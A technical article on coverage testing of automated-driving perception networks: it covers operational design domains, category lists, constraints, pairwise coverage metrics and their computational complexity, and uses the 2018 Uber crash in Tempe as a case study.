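# Coverage Testing of Driving Perception Networks under Real-World Constraints

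## Perception networks, driving conditions and categories

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from a vehicle's sensors, usually camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as where other cars and pedestrians are, where the lanes run and which part of the road is free. An automated vehicle plans its movements from this description, so its plan doesn't account for a pedestrian the network misses. Engineers test the network by comparing its output with the known correct answer for each image, called the ground truth. The ground truth might be a labelled box around every pedestrian, either drawn by hand or supplied by the simulator that generated the image. Coverage testing checks which driving conditions the test images show and which they miss.

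Testers cannot try every possible image. A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images has more than two million digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will record. But nobody has a rule that picks out the realistic ones, and there would still be far too many to test, because a slightly lower sun or a different coat on a pedestrian makes a new image. Any test set is therefore a tiny sample. Testers can infer little about its contents from its size, since even a million images recorded on dry summer days would include no icy roads.

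### Equivalence classes

Testers of conventional software have the same problem on a smaller scale. They divide the inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs on which they expect the program to behave alike, and try a few inputs from each. For a function that sounds a warning above 130 km/h, speeds from 0 to 130 form one class, higher speeds another, and negative values from a broken sensor a third. A test at 80 km/h then stands in for tests at 79 and 81. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lists equivalence class analysis as highly recommended for deriving test cases. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) applies the idea to neural networks by dividing up the driving conditions that the images show.

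Formally, they define functions C₁, …, Cₙ, each of which takes an image d and returns one of finitely many values. Each image therefore has a list of values C(d) = (C₁(d), …, Cₙ(d)). Two images are equivalent exactly when their lists are equal.

Each function corresponds to a category, one aspect of the driving conditions, and its possible results are the values of that category. Three of the six categories in the example that Cheng and colleagues worked through are enough to show the rest of the vocabulary:

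- weather: sunny, cloudy, rainy
- number of lanes in the direction of travel: one, two
- current lane: first, second

A scenario combines one value from each category, for example (rainy, two lanes, first lane), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 scenarios. A single still image can belong to a scenario in this sense, whereas many standards use the word for a traffic situation that unfolds over time, such as a car cutting in. Three of the twelve scenarios place the vehicle in the second lane of a one-lane road. Constraints are rules that exclude such combinations, and a scenario is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints.

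A cell fixes the values of only some categories. If two categories are selected, (rainy, two lanes) is a cell, and it contains two scenarios because the current lane can take either of its two values. Weather and number of lanes give 3 × 2 = 6 cells, weather and current lane give another 6, and the two lane categories give 4, for a total of 16 before any constraint applies. Cells outnumber scenarios here only because the list of categories is so short. Longer lists have far more scenarios than cells, which is why testers measure coverage by cells.

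The method assumes that a system handles inputs in the same category alike, which is much safer to assume of the speed warning than of a network. The warning function compares the speed with 130, so 79 and 81 take the same path through the code. No identifiable part of a trained network has to correspond to "rainy", a value developers chose because it means something to people. Only measurement can show whether the network's output is equally good on two rainy images. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat their method as a complement to methods that check robustness within a scenario, for instance by searching for small changes to an image that alter the network's output.

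### Where the categories come from

A category list starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. An ODD might be limited to daytime motorway driving without snow. Experts look for aspects of the ODD that change either the image or the difficulty of the task.

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, did this at Bosch for a situation from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. A child crosses the road against the rules at an intersection with traffic lights, in front of an approaching car. The domain expert identified ten categories.

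| Category | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 4 | morning, day, evening, night |
| Haze or fog | 2 | no, yes |
| Street condition | 5 | among them dry, wet and icy |
| Sky | 3 | among them cloudy and clear |
| Rain | 2 | no, yes |
| Reflection on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Shadow on the road | 2 | no, yes |
| Type of road user | 2 | adult, child |
| Way of moving | 3 | pedestrian, jogger, cyclist |
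| Contrast with the background | 2 | low, high |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 11,520 scenarios. The same table has only 323 cells of two categories.

Seven of the categories describe how the scene looks, and three describe the person in it. All 11,520 scenarios take place at the same intersection. The table has no category for clothing, although Gladisch and colleagues mention it among the things a pedestrian detector must handle; the contrast category covers it only partly, at best. The omission isn't really a mistake, since any list leaves things out, and Cheng and colleagues describe the criteria that experts propose as incomplete from the start.

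For the road layout, the Bosch group made two further tables, one with seven categories for the road (type, shape, elevation and so on) and one with eight for its lanes. The road table alone spans 272,160 scenarios, and the two together span about 1.8 trillion. The group kept the tables separate so that specialists in computer vision can maintain the table for visual appearance while specialists in driver assistance maintain the road tables. A software tool joins them afterwards. To show the effect of adding a missing category late, the group added road friction with four values (very low, low, normal, high), which multiplied the number of scenarios by four. All the earlier test cases had to count as "normal" because nobody had thought to record friction when making them.

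Experts can draw candidates from several published taxonomies. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorted driving conditions into scenery (everything that does not move), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and airborne particles) and dynamic elements (the traffic and the automated vehicle itself). The British Standards Institution (BSI) published this specification as PAS 1883, and it contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) presents that standard as a hierarchical taxonomy with requirements for the format of an ODD definition. ISO 34503 uses the same three categories and applies to automation Levels 3 and 4, systems that do all the driving within a limited domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that a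 Level 5 system has no such limits and needs no ODD definition. BSI withdrew the 2020 text on 25 March 2025, and its successor, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

The German research project PEGASUS sorted much the same material into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and traffic rules, temporary modifications such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, call these layers the most widely adopted structured ODD model for scenario-based testing. For a category list, the choice between three headings and six layers matters little, because either works as a checklist to avoid omissions.

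Choosing which entries to use is harder. Khastgir's taxonomy includes the satellite positioning system in use, which may matter a lot to the vehicle but doesn't change the camera image, so a tester of a perception network can drop it. The position of the sun (in front, behind, left or right) should probably stay, because it affects glare. A category function must also return exactly one value for each image, but several values in a taxonomy can apply at once. For example, the surface conditions include "icy" and "snow on drivable area", and a road can be both. The tester must then split surface conditions into two yes-or-no categories or define which value takes precedence. The short weather list above has similar problems. A shower in sunshine fits two of its values and, if the ODD includes snow, snowfall fits none.

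### Cutting continuous quantities into ranges

Rain, light and wind have no natural values to list. Somebody has to cut the scale. Khastgir offers these ranges for rain, in millimetres per hour:

| Value | Rain rate (mm/h) |
|---|---|
| Light | below 2.5 |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 |
| Heavy | 7.6 to 50 |
| Violent | 50 to 100 |
| Cloudburst | above 100 |

He classes light above 2,000 lux as day and below 1 lux as night, with low ambient light in between. The rain ranges are suggestions, but the specification requires users to state the time and area over which the rain rate is averaged. Rain varies within seconds and within tens of metres, so a camera can be in much heavier rain than the nearest gauge has recorded.

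Ranges taken from other sources need checking before they can serve as values. In the same document, the suggested bands for cloud cover, in eighths of the sky, are 0 to 1 for a clear sky and 1 to 2 for few clouds, so a sky with exactly one eighth of cloud belongs to both. A program that has to place each image in one class needs a rule for deciding which band applies.

An ODD boundary can also fall in the middle of a range. One of Khastgir's examples is the Capri project, a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, whose ODD allowed rain up to 10 mm/h. With the suggested ranges, this includes all of "light" and "moderate" rain, but only the part of "heavy" from 7.6 to 10 mm/h. If the tester keeps "heavy" as a value, images at 9 mm/h are enough to cover it, and a reader of the coverage report may believe that the network was tested in rain of 40 mm/h. It would be better to end "heavy"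 at 10 mm/h or give the range from 7.6 to 10 its own name.

### Coarse and fine values

The main decision in making the list is how finely to divide each category, and no level of detail is right in general. The table from Bosch has rain as yes or no, so drizzle and a cloudburst share a value, and a test set with nothing but drizzle counts as containing rain. Replacing "yes" with the five ranges above gives six values, including "no rain". This triples the number of scenarios from 11,520 to 34,560 but raises the number of two-category cells only from 323 to 423. A tester who counts pairs therefore has relatively few extra cells to cover after refining one category. Refining all of them, or adding many new ones, increases the number of scenarios far more. Cheng and colleagues calculated that twenty categories with three values each already span 3,486,784,401 scenarios.

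Another approach is to restrict the domain and divide it finely. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, split an ODD into small sections called micro-ODDs and derive test cases for each. Their example is a simulated shunting locomotive at the Munich North freight yard. Weather and time of day stay constant (clear sky, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.), the locomotive has a single task, and its route from one track to another has four sections of increasing complexity. Plain cubes represent all obstacles, which avoids having to list wagons, animals and people. The cubes' edge length ranges from 0 (no obstacle) to 3 metres in half-metre steps. Combining these seven sizes with eight variations of the four sections gives 56 test cases.

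Varying the cube size in fine steps revealed an unexpected failure. The system detected cubes up to almost 2 metres and missed the larger ones. Its obstacle detection grouped the points from a laser scanner into clusters, and with the default settings it failed to form a cluster for a big object. A tester who used the single value "obstacle present" and picked the half-metre cube as the hardest case would have found nothing wrong with detection. The result shows that behaviour can change within a class that looks natural to the person defining it. It does not measure how often such gaps occur in cars, because it comes from a clustering algorithm on a railway rather than a perception network on a road.

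The 56 tests in clear midday weather do not cover fog or dusk. Each of those conditions needs its own micro-ODD, and as micro-ODDs are added, the tester again faces the multiplication of tests avoided at the beginning.

### Descriptions that a computer can check

ODDs were long written as prose or checklists, and both forms cause problems. Khastgir points out that a table can hardly express a dependency such as "motorways, but only when it is not raining". iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, a distributor's summary of ISO 34503, lists conditional statements, objective boundaries and human readability among the requirements for an ODD definition. Prose can meet these requirements, but a test program cannot read it reliably.

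The standards body ASAM addresses this with OpenODD, a data model for recording and exchanging ODDs as spreadsheets or in YAML, a plain-text format that people and programs can read. ASAM scheduled the release of version 1.0.0 for April 2025. OpenODD does not prescribe a taxonomy, which Andreas Richter of Volkswagen praised at ASAM's technical seminar in 2026. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, he also complained that the industry still confuses basic terms such as "ODD", "taxonomy" and "scenario".

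*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes for writing an ODD in OpenODD. In restrictive mode, everything the description does not mention is outside the ODD, while in permissive mode it is inside. If the description never mentions hail, restrictive mode means that the vehicle must not drive in hail and the testers need no images of it. In permissive mode, hail is part of the ODD, but a category list copied from the description omits it, and nobody can detect the omission by reading the list.

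In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) chose the restrictive reading. They wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template sets permitted ranges for quantities, and the software rejects values outside them. For example, if the speed limit has a maximum of 30, entering 31 produces an error message. Some entries, such as driving on the left or the right, have no default, so anyone writing an ODD has to fill them in. Skoglund and colleagues concede that translating the standard's wording into the template is delicate and that the result may contain errors.

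*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) checks the whole description at once, whereas range checks cover one entry at a time. The tool translates an ODD from YAML into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true. If the solver finds none for the ODD alone, the description contradicts itself. If the ODD has a solution but adding the current driving situation leaves none, the situation lies outside the ODD. In the paper's example, a parking assistant works in parking spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, except where a puddle or snow covers the ground and the space lies on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. A snow-covered 13-metre space on a curve and on the shoulder is long enough, but the exception applies, so the solver reports that no solution exists.

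Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They also tried the tool on a manufacturer's own descriptions and report that it worked as intended, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing those descriptions. The tool is public, so others can check it using the examples in its repository or their own. Situations must be described in the ODD's vocabulary. For a camera image, for example, a person or another program first has to decide whether the ground counts as snow-covered.

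## Which combinations of conditions can occur

A program can leave out the second lane of a one-lane road only if a tester has stated a constraint that excludes it. Cheng and colleagues define such a constraint as a logical formula over category values. Its smallest parts state that a category has, or does not have, a certain value. "Or" joins these parts into clauses, and "and" joins the clauses. Logicians call this arrangement conjunctive normal form, and many solvers expect it as input. If N(d) is the number of lanes in image d and L(d) is the vehicle's current lane, the lane rule is a single clause, in which ∨ means "or":

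N(d) ≠ one ∨ L(d) ≠ second

Testers can also write the same rule as a forbidden combination, (one lane, second lane), or as an implication, "one lane → first lane". *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) describes both forms and shows how to convert one into the other. Some rules need an extra step. For example, a road without a traffic light has no light colour, but every category must return a value. Testers can solve this by giving the colour category an empty value and adding two rules, one that makes the colour empty where there is no light and one that forbids the empty value everywhere else.

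Cheng and colleagues' definition requires every possible image to satisfy the constraints. A constraint is therefore a claim about the world that evidence can refute. If a camera records an image that violates a constraint, either the image is mislabelled or the constraint is false.

### Physics, road layout, law and the ODD

Physical rules, such as "rain wets the road" or "no snow in hot weather", apply everywhere, but most have exceptions in borderline cases.

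Structural rules follow from how roads are built and how the tester has defined the categories. The lane rule is structural and about as safe as a rule can be, but the definitions still need care. The paper's lane category counts the lanes on one side of the road. A car overtaking on a country road drives in the oncoming lane, which is neither the first nor the second lane on its own side. The rule still holds, but the category has no value for this position.

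Legal rules are much weaker than structural ones but easy to mistake for them. A tester who turns a law into a constraint assumes that everybody obeys it, but a driver can still get out of a broken-down car on a motorway where walking is illegal.

The developer chooses the ODD limits. Images of snow exist whether or not the vehicle may drive in it, so a "no snow" rule meets the condition of Cheng and colleagues only if "every possible image" means every image from inside the ODD. Something also has to keep the vehicle inside the ODD. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber limited its 2018 road tests in Tempe, Arizona, to speeds of up to 45 mph, roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow. Its software would not start automated driving away from a mapped route, but the human operator was responsible for enforcing the weather limits. Heavy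 rain can begin during a trip, so a tester should drop it from the list only after finding out what the vehicle does when the rain starts.

Wu and colleagues draw a related distinction for software between hard constraints, which exclude combinations that prevent a test from running, and soft constraints, which exclude combinations that testers consider not worth running. ODD limits resemble soft constraints, except that images from outside the ODD are still useful. For example, a vehicle that must stop when it snows has to recognise snow.

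### What the lane rule changes

In the short list of weather and lanes, the lane rule removes one scenario for each kind of weather, leaving 9 of the 12. It removes only one of the 16 pair cells, (one lane, second lane). The cell (rainy, second lane) remains because a rainy road can have two lanes.

The smallest test set that fills every feasible pair cell grows from six tests to seven, even though there are fewer scenarios and cells.

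| Weather | Six tests, no lane rule | Seven tests, with the lane rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | one lane, first; two lanes, second | one lane, first; two lanes, second |
| Cloudy | one lane, second; two lanes, first | one lane, first; two lanes, second; two lanes, first |
| Rainy | one lane, first; two lanes, second | one lane, first; two lanes, second |

Without the lane rule, the minimum is six tests, because weather and number of lanes form six cells and each test fills exactly one of them. One of the six tests in the table is a cloudy scene with the vehicle in the second lane of a one-lane road, which fills both (cloudy, one lane) and (cloudy, second lane). The lane rule makes this test impossible but leaves both cells feasible. Any other test that filled both would also have to put the vehicle in the second lane of a one-lane road, so two tests must replace this one.

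No choice of six tests covers every pair of conditions that can occur. To cover all six combinations of weather and number of lanes, six tests must include exactly one test on a one-lane road and one on a two-lane road for each kind of weather. The one-lane test has to use the first lane, so the two-lane test must use the second lane, or that weather never appears with the second lane. This holds for all three kinds of weather, so covering (two lanes, first lane) requires a seventh test.

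Wu and colleagues report more generally that if a test set contains every combination exactly once, forbidding one combination increases the number of tests required. In the smallest case, with three yes-or-no categories, four tests cover each of the 12 possible pairs once. Forbidding one pair leaves 11 to cover but requires five tests. Other rules reduce the number of tests. If the ODD excludes rain, the list without the lane rule needs four tests instead of six.

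In software testing, a test set like the one with seven tests is called a *constrained covering array*. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) defines it as a set in which every test obeys the constraints and every feasible combination of t values appears in at least one test. Whether a test set has "full coverage" therefore depends on the constraints.

A tester can also make the lane rule unnecessary by merging the two lane categories into one with three values: only lane, first of two, and second of two. Each value can then be combined with any weather. Wu and colleagues list this as one of the oldest ways of handling constraints and note that it tends to produce larger test sets. Here it requires nine tests, because every pair in the new list fixes all three of the old categories. The tester may not realize that covering pairs in the new list means covering triples in the old one.

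The number of scenarios a rule removes depends on how many categories it mentions. Gladisch and colleagues added one rule to their table of 11,520 scenarios, namely that a wet or icy road always shows reflections. The other two rules below are examples calculated for the same table.

| Rule | Scenarios removed (of 11,520) | Pair cells removed (of 323) |
|---|---|---|
| A wet or icy road always shows reflections | 2,304 | 2 |
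| The ODD excludes night | 2,880 | 23 |
| A cloudy day casts no shadow on the road | 480 | 0 |

The reflection rule removes a fifth of the scenarios but only two pairs, (wet, no reflection) and (icy, no reflection). Excluding night removes the pairs of "night" with all 23 values in the other categories. The shadow rule involves three categories (time of day, sky and shadow) and removes no pairs, because any two of the values it excludes together can still occur with a different third value. It therefore doesn't change the pair coverage figure.

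Gladisch and colleagues say they use the reflection rule only for illustration, and it would need checking before anyone relied on it. The shadow rule is more doubtful, because the one scenario they write out in full has a shadow on a dry road by day under a cloudy sky. The image comes from a simulator, so it doesn't prove that such a shadow can occur on a real road, but it shows that "cloudy" in their table allows some sun.

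### Exclusions that no rule states

Rules can together exclude a cell that no single rule excludes. Suppose rain, wet road and reflections are three yes-or-no categories. Under one rule, rain makes the road wet, and under another, a wet road shows reflections. The cell (rain, no reflections) is then impossible, because the road would have to be wet from the rain but dry because there are no reflections.

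The three categories have 12 pair cells. The two rules each exclude one cell directly and imply that a third cannot occur, so nine remain. If a program subtracts only the two stated exclusions, it divides by ten instead of nine. A test set that fills every cell that can occur then gets 90%, and the testers will look for an image to fill a cell that cannot be filled.

Such exclusions arise when every value of some category is blocked. In the example, rain blocks "dry" and the lack of reflections blocks "wet", which leaves no value for the road surface. Wu and colleagues describe algorithms that search for this pattern, add each exclusion they find to the list, and repeat until they find no more. The list can become long, and every program that uses it has to keep it in memory.

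Alternatively, the tester can check each cell with a satisfiability solver. The program fixes the cell's values, and the solver checks whether the remaining categories can take values that satisfy all the constraints. For (rain, no reflections), the solver finds no valid road surface, so the cell does not count. For (no rain, no reflections), it returns a complete scenario with a dry road. Because the solver applies all the constraints together, the tester does not need to work out their consequences in advance.

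### How hard the computation is

Cheng and colleagues prove that computing the exact share of all feasible scenarios that appear in a data set is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of counting problems such as finding how many ways a logical formula can be made true. The proof concerns only the denominator of the share, which is the number of feasible scenarios. If every category has two values, counting these scenarios is the same task as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which is a standard #P-complete problem. No known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of categories.

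A computer can go through all 11,520 scenarios of the Bosch table one by one, but this soon becomes impractical as the list of conditions grows. Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez (2021), in *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*, multiplied out the factors in a table from ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking down. They got 169,554,739,200 combinations, before adding details such as the amount of snow or the speed of other cars.

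Coverage of k categories at a time avoids counting scenarios. For n categories with at most v values each, there are at most

(n choose k) · vᵏ

cells, where "n choose k" is the number of ways to select k categories out of n. With twenty categories of three values, this gives 190 × 9 = 1,710 pair cells and 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 triple cells. (Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 for the triples, which is 1,140 × 9.) One solver call per cell establishes which cells are feasible, and adding up the feasible ones, with weights if there are any, gives the number to divide by. For a fixed k the number of calls grows polynomially with n. The exponent is k, however, so "fixed" has to mean small. At k = 10, the same twenty categories have about 10.9 billion cells, more than the 3.5 billion scenarios.

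Cheng and colleagues summarise this by saying that k-projection coverage can be computed "in NP", which needs some care. NP contains yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Coverage is a number, so it cannot itself be in NP. These related questions show where it belongs:

- "Is this cell feasible?" is in NP. Any scenario in the cell that satisfies the constraints proves it.
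- "Is coverage at most 90%?" is also in NP. If the data fill 90 cells, a list of 100 feasible cells, each with a scenario, is a proof.
- "Is coverage at least 90%?" belongs to the mirror-image class coNP, where every "no" has such a proof. To confirm a "yes", somebody has to show that enough of the empty cells are impossible, and no short proof of that is known in general.

A program can compute the exact figure in polynomial time if it can call a satisfiability solver and each call counts as a single step. This places the problem in the complexity class FPᴺᴾ. If there are no constraints, every cell is feasible, and the program can compute the figure in polynomial time without a solver.

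In the worst case, a single solver call can still take exponential time, but in practice the program can skip most calls. A correctly labelled image that satisfies the rules already proves that its cells are feasible, so only the empty cells need checking. Each scenario the solver finds also proves many other cells feasible, up to 190 pairs in a list of twenty categories. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which suitable techniques for handling constraints cut the time to generate a test set from hours to seconds.

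### Missing rules and false rules

If a rule is missing, some cells can never be filled. Without the lane rule, the best possible pair coverage in the three-category example is 15 out of 16, or 94%. At least this error can be detected, because someone who inspects the empty cell can see that it requires the second lane of a one-lane road and add the rule.

Simulated images make the error harder to notice. In conventional software, an impossible combination often stops the test from running, but a simulator will render heavy rain on a dry road if its settings allow it, and the image then fills a cell. If the network misses a pedestrian in that image, engineers may spend days investigating a failure that cannot happen on a real road. Wu and colleagues warn that in software, too, a test that breaks a constraint can run and give a result that looks like a real fault.

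Impossible tests can also hide gaps in the coverage of possible combinations. Suppose one of the six planned tests in the table above is a cloudy scene in the second lane of a one-lane road, which nobody can produce. Dropping that test leaves (cloudy, one lane) and (cloudy, second lane) untested, although both occur every day and are listed as covered in the plan. Wu and colleagues call this the masking effect.

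A false rule does more harm, because it removes real conditions from the list and the coverage figure does not show that they are missing. For example, rain does not always make the road wet. The road is still mostly dry when the first drops fall, it stays dry under a bridge, and it can be icy in freezing rain. In the Bosch table, a street can be wet or icy but not both, so a rule that rain implies "wet" would delete the pair (rain, icy). A test set with no images of rain on an icy street could then reach 100% coverage.

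Adding a constraint can never lower coverage if the existing images satisfy it, because they cover the same scenarios as before and the number of allowed scenarios stays the same or falls. In a small example from Cheng and colleagues, with three categories of three values each, six images cover three of the 27 scenarios, so coverage is 3/27, or 1/9. One constraint removes six scenarios, none of them in the data, and coverage rises to 3/21, or 1/7. A team that is short of images can therefore raise its coverage by adding constraints, which is a good reason to have someone else review them.

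A reviewer can start with two checks. The first is to have the solver print all the excluded pair cells, including the implied ones, and judge each one. For the reflection rule, this means judging two entries, which takes about a minute, instead of reading 2,304 excluded scenarios. The second is to check the labelled recordings against the rules and look at every violation. This catches a false rule only if the recordings contain an exception and the labels show it.

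Published research is of limited help in the review. Of the 129 papers on constraints that Wu and colleagues collected, 106 deal with generating tests from existing constraints. Only a few address where the constraints come from or whether they are right. The survey ends in 2018, so the proportion may have changed.

### The jaywalking assumption in Tempe

One of Uber's automated test vehicles, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The central reservation had four signs prohibiting crossing there, but also a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path.

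According to the NTSB, the vehicle's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a car. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It had no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross the road only by tracking their movement while continuously classifying them as pedestrians. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

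This was an assumption in the design of the driving system, and the NTSB's account includes no category list or coverage figure. It still closely resembles a false constraint, because the design treated a legal rule as a fact about how people behave. A tester could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a list has three values for light (day, dusk, night), three for the type of road user (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle) and two for the place (crosswalk, elsewhere). It has 21 pair cells. A rule that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks removes one cell, and a test set that fills the other 20 reaches 100% coverage without showing a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, where the victim was.

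People at Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, and their training covered jaywalkers. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross away from a crosswalk.

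The assumption was one of several causes of the crash. The operator was watching a video on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The software also delayed braking for one second after it detected the emergency, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Uber should have expected some pedestrians to cross illegally, and the NTSB listed the company's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk.

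### Rare and impossible

The accident record for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian killed or injured in the previous ten years. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day, along about 500 feet of road without a sidewalk, though the NTSB notes that a nearby concert probably raised the number. The lack of recorded pedestrian casualties therefore did not mean that pedestrians were absent.

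Inferring rules from missing data saves work. Wu and colleagues describe a proposal that searches the web for pairs of values and excludes any pair with very few hits. This may sometimes work for software settings, but it would exclude combinations of driving conditions merely because few people have seen or written about them. The proposal's inventors reported only preliminary experiments.

Many relations between conditions are tendencies that a yes-or-no rule cannot express. Madala and colleagues use such relations to decide how many conditions to combine in testing. They look for conditions that influence each other, such as weather and the state of the road, and combine as many conditions as there are in the largest mutually dependent group. In their example, weather has four values, the state of the road three and the time of day three. Only weather and road depend on each other, so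 the testers cover every pair of values, which takes 12 combinations instead of 36. These 12 have to include rain on a dry road, which a constraint would have excluded.

Conditions that are unrelated in the world can still combine to make an image harder to interpret. Rain doesn't depend on the time of day, but a camera image of headlights on a wet road at night can be much harder to interpret than one with only rain or only darkness.

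Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes replacing the division into possible and impossible with probabilities. The modeller first states how often each value occurs on its own, for example from weather statistics, and then describes how the categories depend on each other. A strict exclusion becomes a conditional probability of zero:

P(snow | warm or hot) = 0

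Algorithms then compute how often each combination occurs, while keeping the stated frequency of every single value. Suppose, for illustration, that it snows 5% of the time and that the temperature is cold 30% of the time and warm otherwise. If the two were independent, snow in warm weather would have a probability of 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%. The rule sets this to zero, so all the snow has to fall in the cold, and it snows during one sixth of the cold periods (5% / 30%). The frequencies can also expose errors that a logical rule alone cannot. If the tables had snow 5% of the time but cold only 3% of the time, no distribution could match these frequencies and satisfy the rule, so the model would have to contain an error.

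The modeller can adjust the strength of looser relations to make a combination of conditions rare without excluding it. For instance, fog is less common when the sun is high, and a noise parameter determines how often the two still occur together.

Zeros still need the same scrutiny as constraints. Wiesbrock first rules out snow at "warm" and "hot" temperatures. He later reduces the temperature scale to two values and groups "chilly" with the warm ones, so snow can fall only when it is "cold" or "very cold". This may exclude a real condition, depending on where "chilly" begins, because wet snow can fall a degree or two above freezing.

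Wiesbrock also objects to combinatorial test selection in general, because it ignores how often conditions occur and so cannot measure how reliable a system will be in use. That is a fair objection to estimating a failure rate from such tests, but selecting tests by frequency can miss rare conditions. If a cell accounts for one image in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 images has about a 10% chance of including an image from it, whereas coverage by cells lists the cell for testing however rare it is.

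Wiesbrock calls a test set complete if it has data for every class whose probability is not negligible. Even with a probabilistic model, somebody has to choose the probability below which a class can be left out. The number of trips matters for that choice. If a pedestrian crossed between junctions on one trip in a thousand, Uber's vehicles would have encountered about 50 such pedestrians in their 50,000 drives along the route.

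## Measuring coverage of pairs and triples of conditions

Once a program has the list of feasible cells, measuring coverage is mostly counting. To measure pairs, the program selects two categories, goes through their feasible cells and notes which ones contain at least one test image. It repeats this for every other pair of categories and adds up the results. To measure triples, it selects three categories at a time. In its simplest form, k-projection coverage is

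coverage = feasible cells with at least one image / all feasible cells

"Projection" means ignoring every category except the selected ones, which turns a scenario into a cell.

*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes an open-source tool that does this calculation and demonstrates it on six photos of one place on the A9 motorway near Munich. The example uses five categories: weather (three values), day or night, inner or outer lane, curvature (three values), and dry or wet surface. These combine into 72 scenarios, of which the photos cover six (8.3%). There are 57 pair cells, of which the photos fill 32 (56%). Each photo fills ten pair cells, one for each pair of categories, but the photos repeat many pairs. The tool also proposes the image that would add most to the coverage, in this case a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend in the inner lane, which would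 fill seven more cells.

Users can add constraints. The paper's example forbids sunny nights, which leaves 56 cells and raises coverage slightly, to 57%. Under this rule, a clear night fits none of the three weather values (cloudy, rainy, sunny).

The calculation needs a label for every category on every image, as Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) state in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*. Many datasets lack such labels.

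The formula pools all the cells instead of averaging the results for each pair of categories, so categories with many values count for more. In the Bosch table, time of day and street condition account for 20 of the 323 pair cells, while rain and shadow account for four. A tester who splits a category into more values therefore increases its influence on the coverage figure.

### How the number of cells grows

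The choice of k strongly affects the result. The table compares the Bosch list, constrained by the rule that wet and icy roads show reflections, to an unconstrained list of twenty categories with three values each.

| Cells of | Bosch list | Twenty categories of three values |
|---|---|---|
| one category | 27 | 60 |
| two categories | 321 | 1,710 |
| three categories | 2,217 | 30,780 |
| four categories | 9,866 | 392,445 |
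| all categories (scenarios) | 9,216 | 3,486,784,401 |

In the Bosch list, cells of four categories already outnumber the scenarios, so counting them saves nothing.

Full coverage needs far fewer images than there are cells, because each image fills one cell for every selection of k categories. With twenty categories, one image fills 190 pair cells, or one ninth of the total, so covering all pairs takes at least nine images. Covering all triples takes at least 27. The true minimum is usually higher, because images inevitably fill some of the same cells.

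A coverage figure means little unless the tester also states k. The test cases that Gladisch and colleagues already had for their intersection covered only 14 of the 9,216 feasible scenarios (0.15%), but 175 of the 321 pair cells (54.5%). Full coverage of triples guarantees full coverage of pairs, since an image in a triple cell is also in the three pair cells that triple contains. The reverse doesn't hold, because a test set can show rain at night, pedestrians at night and pedestrians in rain without ever showing a pedestrian on a rainy night.

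### Requiring more than one image

In the simple formula, one image is enough to cover a cell. Cheng and colleagues, in their paper on projection coverage, let the tester require more by attaching a weight to each value. The weights of the values in a cell determine how many images the cell needs. If N(c) is the number of images in cell c and r(c) is the required number, then

coverage = Σ min(N(c), r(c)) / Σ r(c)

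Both sums run over the feasible cells of every selection of k categories. Because of the minimum, surplus images in one cell cannot make up for missing images in another. If all required numbers are 1, the formula reduces to the simple one.

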